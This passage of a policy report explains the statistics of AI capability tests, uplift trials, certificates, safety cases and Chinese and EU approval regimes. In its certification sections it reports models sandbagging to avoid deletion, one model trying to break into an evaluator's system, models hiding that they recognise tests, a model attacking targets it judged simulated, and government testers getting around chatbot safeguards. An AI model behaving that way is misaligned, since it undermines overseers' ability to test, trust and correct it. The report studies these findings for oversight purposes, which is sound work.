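A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If it solved 300 of 500 tasks, the score would still be 60%, but the margin would shrink to about 4 points and the interval would run from about 56% to 64%.

Suppose a rule requires stronger security for any model that can solve more than half of such tasks. The smaller test is inconclusive, because its result is reasonably consistent with a true rate of 48%. The larger test shows fairly clearly that the model is above the threshold. If the threshold were 70%, the larger test would show that the model was below it, and the smaller one would again be inconclusive. If it were 60%, neither test could show whether the model was above or below it.

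Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide what happens when the interval includes the threshold. A cautious government might act whenever the upper end of the interval is above the threshold, while one more worried about needless restrictions might wait until the lower end is above it too. The choice also affects what kind of test companies want. Under the cautious rule, they have a reason to ask for more tasks, because the uncertainty from a small test can be enough to trigger restrictions. Under the other rule, they may prefer a small, imprecise test.

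Running 50 tasks ten times each gives less information than running 500 different tasks. If the model always solves the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 20, the repeats add nothing, and the interval is still about 46% to 74%. AISI therefore calculates a success rate for each task first. It then divides the standard deviation of those rates, a measure of how much they vary, by the square root of the number of tasks to get the *standard error*. AISI's published error bars generally show one standard error on either side of the score, so doubling them gives roughly a 95% interval.

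Zero Energy is an extreme case of the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). For 12 successes out of 12, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. An exact method gives an interval of about 74% to 100%, but that interval describes only repeated attacks on one network. Officials can't use it to estimate how often the model would succeed against other networks, and more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't help.

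More advanced methods can help with part of this. AISI's HiBayES software models attempts, tasks and groups of tasks together, and its optstop tool runs more tests only where the results aren't yet precise enough. But no statistical method can correct for tasks that don't resemble the feared harm.

### Uplift trials with human participants

An *uplift trial* measures the harm more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The tester recruits participants who resemble the people it fears would misuse the model, often novices, and randomly divides them into two groups. Both groups get the same task, and normally both may search the internet, but only one may use the model. If the groups are large enough, random assignment should even out differences in skill and motivation.

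Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and that 20 succeed without the model and 35 with it. The gain is 15 percentage points. The uncertainty in both groups contributes to the interval:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100)

This gives a range of about 3 to 27 points. Zero is outside the range, so the model probably did help. If the law restricted any model with measurable uplift, this trial would be enough to restrict the model. If the law restricted only models with an uplift of more than 10 points, the trial would be inconclusive, because the true gain could be 5 points or 25. With the same success rates, the trial would need about 600 people in each group to raise the lower end of the range to 10. Few laboratories could recruit 1,200 suitable novices for a difficult chemistry task. A government that wants a precise threshold may have to pay for trials of that size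 or make decisions with considerable doubt.

AISI has run a real trial of this kind in biology. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds means fewer than 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of people would succeed unaided, about 54% would succeed with the model. If only 5% would succeed unaided, about 20% would succeed with it. In the invented trial above, the odds rose by a factor of only 2.2.

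The British result is strong evidence that the models helped people write a plan, but not that people could carry it out. In other internal studies, AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since more determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

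Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that randomised trials are difficult to run on a technology that changes fast while more people adopt it. A newer model may be on sale before the trial of the old one ends, so results go out of date quickly. The comparison group is also hard to define once most people use AI in everyday life. Comparing a new model with the internet alone shows roughly how much danger AI has added in total. Comparing it with the best free model shows how much the new release would add. A new model might have a large uplift on the first measure and almost none on the second, and its maker could then argue that holding back the release would achieve little.

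Two teams that made different choices could therefore report very different uplift for the same model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", is intended to bring some consistency. CAISSI published this draft guidance on 24 November 2026 as SP 2400-801.

### Reporting to decision-makers

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the Trends Report, on 18 December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models and covers those released up to October 2025. The table shows some of the main changes, using the best models at each time.

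| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | About 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Biology questions, compared with experts' scores | About 40% below, 2022 | About 60% above, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
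| Expert time needed to get around one model's protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI found a way around the protections of every system it tested, despite the encouraging result in the last row. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of the protections seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company put into them, and they were often much weaker outside biology.

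Several of these measurements already look out of date. The Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Task lengths here are experts' estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling had become faster. In July it estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap may be the most useful figure for a minister, because it suggests how long the country has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, before it reaches open-weight models, whose protections people can remove.

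The public gets less detail than officials do. The Trends Report doesn't name the models behind its results, so legislators can't use it to find out whether a particular company's product is becoming riskier. AISI also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks. The Zero Energy results do name the models, and they had a quick practical effect. The day after AISI published them, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

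## Can a test result support a certificate?

The Zero Energy results prove that two models can do something, but a certificate usually has to support a negative claim, such as that a model won't help a novice make a weapon. Testers can't observe that directly, so somebody has to infer from a test record with no failures that the model is acceptable in use.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for this inference. The test needs enough trials to detect failures at the rate that matters. Its inputs have to resemble those the model will meet in use. Good results also have to reflect a lasting property of the model, so that they would hold for questions outside the test. AI products can also change, so the model people use next month may differ from the one tested in the laboratory. Even if the inference holds, someone still has to decide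 how many failures are acceptable.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 0.004%, so the laboratory can dismiss a rate that high. Lower rates are harder to dismiss because a clean record could easily be luck. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians set the chance at 5% and solve for p:

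(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in this formula, known as the *rule of three*, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 clean trials, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. At 0.3%, 100 million uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

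| Clean, independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | Fewer than 1 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) works through the last row for ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes avoid billions of trials by proving that a program handles most inputs correctly and sampling only the small remainder. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes mathematical guarantees for single features or layers of an AI model, but researchers still have to extend them to whole systems.

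At 95% confidence, if a regulator tested 100 models whose true failure rates were exactly at the limit, about five would pass by luck. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certification, argues that regulators and the law have to allow for such errors. It also warns that its cautious method could reject models that are safe enough.

The rarer a failure is, the less evidence a clean test record provides. Kaur's example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Suppose an official thinks a model's failure rate on such requests is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Existing tests can therefore support claims about common failures, but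 Kaur finds them several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic ones.

Writing more questions is an inefficient way to close that gap. If a skilled attack would defeat an unsafe model's protections 90% of the time and a safe model's 10% of the time, then by Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ready-made prompts. These figures are illustrative, and a tester may not know how often the attack would succeed against a safe model. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model can't help the tester tell them apart, however high its success rate.

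All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, but misuse is hard to sample because attackers search for a request that works, then repeat it and share it, rather than sending requests at random. With agents, the attacker may also be able to continue from the last successful step instead of starting again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore argues that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk from a whole campaign only if the tester also models what the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

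### A floor instead of a peak

Most published AI scores describe how often a model succeeds on one try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several tries. These scores make sense for a dangerous ability, since an attacker may need only one success. But a certifier judging whether people can depend on a model needs to know how often it succeeds on every try.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models answer correctly on a single try with how often they do so consistently. It uses questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model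 would get all 16 answers right if it answered every question in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Single-try scores can greatly understate the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when the researchers required consistency.

Some drop is unavoidable. If errors were independent, a model that is right 99% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time, and one that is right 97% of the time would do so only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors cluster, and a model often fails the same question repeatedly. A certifier therefore needs varied questions as well as repeated ones. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the other three questions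 caused few failures, so a test made up of only those three would have missed the fault.

These scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that some model had already failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which may not matter for a product that handles only text. Individual volunteers got about 91% right on the subset of the final questions they tried.

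### When the tester hasn't seen the model's full ability

A certificate that a model *can't* do something depends on how hard the tester tried to get the model to do it. A better scaffold or a simple change of settings can raise a model's score. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% on the consistency measure with minimal reasoning before it answered, and 45% with high reasoning effort. A certificate based on the lower setting would no longer apply once a customer chose the higher one.

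A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had told the model to preserve itself.

Cheating can inflate a model's score. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some.

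### Models that suspect a test

Test results are weakest as evidence of how a model will behave in real use when the model can tell tests from real use. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those cases. A model could suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic says it wants.

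Some evidence suggests that the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during automated audits and linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed those choices, an omission cheema (2026) criticized in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, a certifier can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

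Testers can't reliably tell from a model's answers alone whether it has recognised a test. According to IAPS, British testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests slightly less often and disclosed this in 11%. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

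Other companies' models can recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The leading closed models did much better than chance. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-weight models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 80% of the time.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model could pass a test and still exceed a certificate's limit. Suppose the certificate allows a model to scheme against its operators in at most 10% of relevant cases, and the model schemes in 5% of the tests. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it sees no signs of a test, the real rate is 25%. Averaging more tests of the same kind can't reveal the difference. The tester has to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks in settings that look like tests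 and settings that look like ordinary use.

The example is hypothetical, but Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

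Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes experiments that recreated AISI's July accident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated. A regulator can therefore be more confident in refusing a certificate after a failed test than in granting one after a clean test.

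### Protections that fail in use

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, found that all four gave its staff feasible information for planning attacks, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the staff got around them with common techniques. The information wasn't new, but GAO was concerned that the platforms could turn it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

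A certifier who checked only whether the safeguards reacted would have recorded that they worked in all four cases. But four successful attempts by government investigators don't show how often a real criminal would succeed, and companies may have improved their protections since the spring. Given the GAO findings, a certificate can't claim that nobody can get past the protections, but it could still state how much effort skilled testers needed. AISI already measures this in hours of expert time, though the figure can fall sharply once somebody publishes a working attack.

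### Changes after the test

Companies can retrain a model, adjust its filters or connect it to customers' email without changing the product's name. During the Google researchers' project, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out of their results. A certificate that identified the product only as "Gemini 3.5 Flash" would then have covered answers from an uncertified model.

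Customers may also change a model by connecting it to new tools or, if they have the weights, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can remove refusals that the original tester recorded.

### What should the certificate cover?

A certifier could certify the model itself, meaning one fixed set of weights. This suits tests of dangerous abilities, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file can show whether anyone has changed it. But the weights only partly determine whether a product is dangerous. The same model may be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous with access to a company's network, and many of a closed model's protections are programs separate from the weights.

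A certificate for the deployed system would cover the model together with its filters, tools, settings and permitted uses. This is closer to what people use, so a tester can make more realistic claims about it. This approach would also require far more certificates, since thousands of businesses may build different products on one model. Each certificate would become outdated whenever the business changed a component.

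A certifier could also examine the developer's safety process, for example whether the company tests every release, acts on bad results and keeps its weights secure. Some US proposals would give this work to licensed private auditors. Such a certificate can remain valid through many updates, which makes it practical for companies that release new versions every few weeks. But a company may follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, especially if nobody knows how to test for the danger.

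A system certificate, supported by checks on the developer's process between tests, seems the most informative option for a closed model with a high-risk use. That combination doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can't control what people do with them after downloading them. A certifier would have to test the model assuming that someone will remove its protections.

### Safety cases

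A developer can bring these kinds of evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer begins with a main claim, for example that the system won't give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, explains how each one supports the main claim, and attaches evidence. One part of the argument might rest on an uplift trial and another on attempts to defeat the filters. An assessor can then ask whether the main claim would still hold if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

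Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four separate arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and its alignment tests. The company lists the possibility that the models recognised the tests among the report's limitations. If they did, the last argument would be weaker, but the other three might still hold.

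An outsider needs access to the evidence to check such an argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. This scrutiny is useful, but a certifier would need to examine the underlying tests and be free to publish a refusal to certify.

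Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection to how AI researchers use safety cases. In their view, the typical argument is that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any. Aircraft engineers argue from design decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases is bad for developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

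AI developers may be unable to meet the standard that the comparison with aircraft implies. Engineers understand much better why a wing holds than anyone understands why a model refuses a request. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A safety case for a frontier model may therefore have to rely heavily on containing the model and monitoring what it does. But monitoring is getting harder, in some respects faster than the same AISI researchers had expected, so a safety case that is sound when written might be unsound several months later.

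### Expiry dates and re-testing

An expiry date limits how long people can rely on old evidence. It is useful even if the company changes nothing, because other people may find better attacks or build tools that make the same model more capable. Feakins and colleagues say developers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

A model could change significantly the week after it is certified, so a certificate needs conditions that trigger a new test, as well as a fixed date. Obvious conditions are new weights, access to new tools, weaker filters, a serious incident and the publication of a working attack. Evidence that the model had recognised the original tests should also count. The certifier would need to consider small changes together, since a company could otherwise make a large change in many small steps.

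Badly designed rules for suspending a certificate could make products less safe. If every change to a filter suspended the certificate, a company that discovered a weakness would have a reason to delay the repair. A sensible rule would let the company install an urgent fix immediately and test the new version soon afterwards.

Re-testing accounts for change over time, but it doesn't make a small sample large or a recognisable test realistic. A laboratory that repeats the same 1,000 trials every six months gets a more recent result with the same limitations.

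### Is an imperfect certificate better than none?

Supporters of certification point out that buyers and officials have to make decisions anyway, often with little evidence beyond the company's own claims. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certificates could give them usable information now, while legislation catches up. On this view, the law would set minimum requirements, technical standards would make them specific, and certifiers would check products against the standards. Kaur's comparison with medicine also supports the case for certification. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept drug trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims companies made from them.

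People may read "certified" as "safe" and take fewer precautions than they would without a certificate. A company could also advertise a narrow result as a general endorsement. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* acknowledges that many buyers may care more about price and convenience than about certification, in which case a certificate would have little effect.

Test results could support a certificate stating, for example, that independent testers spent 200 hours attacking a named version of a system, with its normal protections on, and found no way to obtain a specified kind of help. The certificate would also give the limits of the tests, its expiry date and the changes that would end it sooner. A hospital or a bank could use that information to decide what further precautions it needs, but the evidence can't support a certificate that a frontier model is safe.

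## How does China approve AI services before they reach the public?

Chinese officials decide whether a company may offer a particular AI service to the public, but they don't certify that a model is safe. By 31 October 2026 they had accepted 1,245 services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system. A developer tests its own model against published thresholds, submits the results, and gives officials an account so that they can question the model themselves. If the officials are satisfied, the service gets a filing number and can launch.

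### Which services have to file?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August and are binding, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes almost every chatbot and image generator available to the public. A company that develops a model for its own staff, or sells only abroad, doesn't have to file.

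The CAC built this procedure on an older and milder one. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to send the regulator some details within ten working days of starting a service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that officials had added a much harder procedure for generative AI, which a company must complete before launch, although the wording of Article 17 suggests that the older procedure would apply. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous researcher, interviewed Chinese lawyers for the paper between April and June 2024. They described a poorly formalised system that kept changing, so some details may be different now.

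The process is easier for businesses that build an application on a model another company has already filed. They register the application with the local CAC office, which mainly keeps a record and doesn't examine the model again. Businesses had registered 955 applications this way by the end of October 2026.

### From self-assessment to listing

A developer normally begins with the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then prepares a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The developer can pay an outside agency to do the testing, but Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that almost every company did its own. The 2024 technical rules required the company's legal representative and the managers responsible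 for safety and legal compliance to sign an in-house report.

The developer sends these documents to the CAC office in its province and creates accounts for officials to test the model. If the officials dislike the model's answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do this testing. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the documents to Beijing.

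The CAC publishes the names of successful services in periodic notices. In the latest, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), it also reminds companies to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number where users can see them.

Developers can't formally fail the review. If officials aren't satisfied with a model, its developer can keep revising it but can't launch the service in the meantime. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or learn why a model was delayed.

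Companies that launch a product without filing risk losing it. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and other violations. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers all the violations, so it doesn't show how many products were unfiled. Huawei has also started checking for filings in its app store, which helps enforce the rule without government inspections.

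Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that officials were withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The repeated testing supports Sheehan, so a public chatbot's filing number is in effect a licence. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also classifies the system as approval before market entry.

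### The thresholds

The Interim Measures require lawful training data and content consistent with "core socialist values", but they set no pass marks. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued by two state standards agencies as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), replaced that document on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own products have to meet the standard, helped draft it.

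The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are mostly political or criminal, such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongdoing, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The main numerical tests have the same pass marks as in 2024.

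| What the developer checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
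| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". They keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and update the question banks monthly.

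The limit on wrong refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss them in an acceptable way, which is harder than avoiding them.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People and software each find 93% of 1,000 answers acceptable, and the training data passes both checks. The model refuses 97% of the 300 questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 8% of the 300 it should answer, so it fails for being too cautious. The company retrains it to refuse less. It now refuses only 4% of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses only 94% of those it should refuse, so it fails again. After further training, it refuses 4.3% of the questions it should answer and 95.7% of those it should refuse, and it passes.

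Because the sample is so small, a model with a true refusal rate of 93% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, by refusing at least 285 of 300 questions. The developer draws the sample itself, so it could draw another after narrowly failing.

The 90% pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about separatism, so a random sample of 1,000 might include about 25 of them. The model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5%. The refusal test or the officials would probably catch such a failure on a political subject, but might miss one on trade secrets. Developers apply the pass mark to the model's output before any separate filtering, so customers may see fewer bad answers than the score implies.

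National standards marked "GB/T" are recommendations, not law, but companies need the CAC's acceptance, and a provincial office can ask for more than the standard does. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Bit Wise points out that the required tests don't include deliberate attempts to trick a model. A model might refuse a direct question about a banned subject but answer it when the user claims to be doing academic research.

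### How many services, and how long does approval take?

The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and officials accepted almost 500 more in the first ten months of 2026. The pace increased during the year, from 48 new filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October, according to the CAC. These counts don't show whether the CAC has more testers or does lighter checks. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models.

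In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025. Reviews typically took two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. Companies that update their models every few weeks mostly don't have to repeat the review, because the register tracks families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, appear as one entry. The national standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". This gap probably makes the system much less burdensome for developers, and it also means the model behind a filing number may be very different from the one officials tested.

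Foreign companies face the same procedure. According to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026), Apple got approval on 15 July 2026 for Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones, and would reportedly offer it with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. Six other services that run on phones, including Huawei's and Samsung's, completed their filings at the same time.

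Chinese developers' costs include cleaning training data and employing staff to monitor content. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for looser controls on training data and for more of the checking to be done on model outputs. Bit Wise suggested that companies might focus on business customers or launch abroad first to avoid the wait, though there is less evidence on whether they did.

Some local governments also pay companies to file. Qian found that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, had raised its rewards from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000), and that dozens of cities offered one-off payments for each filing. Some companies may therefore file products they would not otherwise have launched, so the number of filings is a poor measure of innovation.

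### Content control and dangerous capabilities

Most of these tests measure whether a model produces forbidden content, not how much it could help someone break into a bank's network or make a weapon. The standard does address some security risks, since a model that encouraged terrorism would violate it and developers have to check for hidden backdoors. But it has no equivalent of a cyber range or an uplift trial, and it doesn't require developers to find out what a model can do when an expert pushes it as far as possible.

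In a 2024 technical document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. The document included no test for these risks. The draft of the national standard dropped the passage, as Bit Wise noted, and the final list of 31 risks has no category for such abilities.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 illustrates the difference. The model's maker, Z.ai, has filed models in China, yet GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's step-by-step hacking tasks. CAISI ran it without the filters and monitoring of a Chinese public service, so Chinese officials may not have missed anything that users in China could exploit. But testing against the national standard's thresholds would not have revealed this weakness.

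Outside the filing system, Chinese bodies study severe risks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped draft the 2024 document, published tests of leading models in July 2025 that covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. These tests are much closer to UK AISI's work than the filing process is, but a company doesn't need a good result from the laboratory to get a filing number.

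The government has also begun to write broader rules. In October 2025 it updated the Cybersecurity Law, which now directs the state to strengthen monitoring and assessment of AI risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes draft guidelines for responding to emergencies involving generative AI, and argues that China could extend its existing assessments to more severe threats. In July 2026 the main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

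At least some of China's rules seem to cover AI agents. The CAC included agents among the products it acted against in its 2026 campaign, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that the CAC and two ministries have also issued a policy on developing agents and standardising their use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the rules do not reach agents at all, which seems too strong. Agents are still harder to assess, because a bank of questions and answers can't show what an agent will do when it has access to a company's files. Separate rules on human-like AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, address a different harm by forbidding companies from designing them to foster dependence or control users psychologically.

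### Does the system show that a ministry can test at scale?

Supporters of state testing can point out that China has solved several problems that troubled the British institute. Officials get access before launch from both domestic and foreign companies, without needing an invitation. If they find a problem, the company can't launch until it fixes it. They have handled more than a thousand services while Chinese companies continued to release competitive models. Generative AI services in China now have more than 700 million users, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), so the government has managed this in one of the world's largest markets.

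Critics would answer that the state has mostly shown it can enforce censorship at scale. The best-documented tests concern the content of a model's answers, the developer does much of the testing, and officials don't publish their results. A model can also become far more capable after its first filing without appearing in the register again. The system doesn't cover models that companies use only internally, so if a Chinese company had an accident like those of summer 2026 with an unreleased model, the filing procedure would have given officials no reason to examine that model beforehand.

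The supporters are right that China could enforce tests for dangerous abilities through its provincial offices, its legal filing requirement and its power to keep products off the market. But the present system's speed depends on tests that a company can run with a bank of questions and a few reviewers. Human trials and realistic hacking exercises need scarcer experts and much more time, and China has not shown that it could run them for hundreds of services a year. It would probably have to reserve them for a few of the most capable models, which the CAC's register doesn't currently identify.

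## What does the European Union certify, and what can it only inspect?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two separate sets of rules. Makers of AI systems for risky uses, such as ranking job applicants, must put them through a conformity assessment and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and report to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can inspect a model, restrict it or fine its developer, but nobody certifies the model, and the EU has no equivalent of the filing number that a Chinese chatbot needs before launch.

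In December 2026 only the rules for models apply. EU legislators have postponed the conformity assessments until December 2027 at the earliest.
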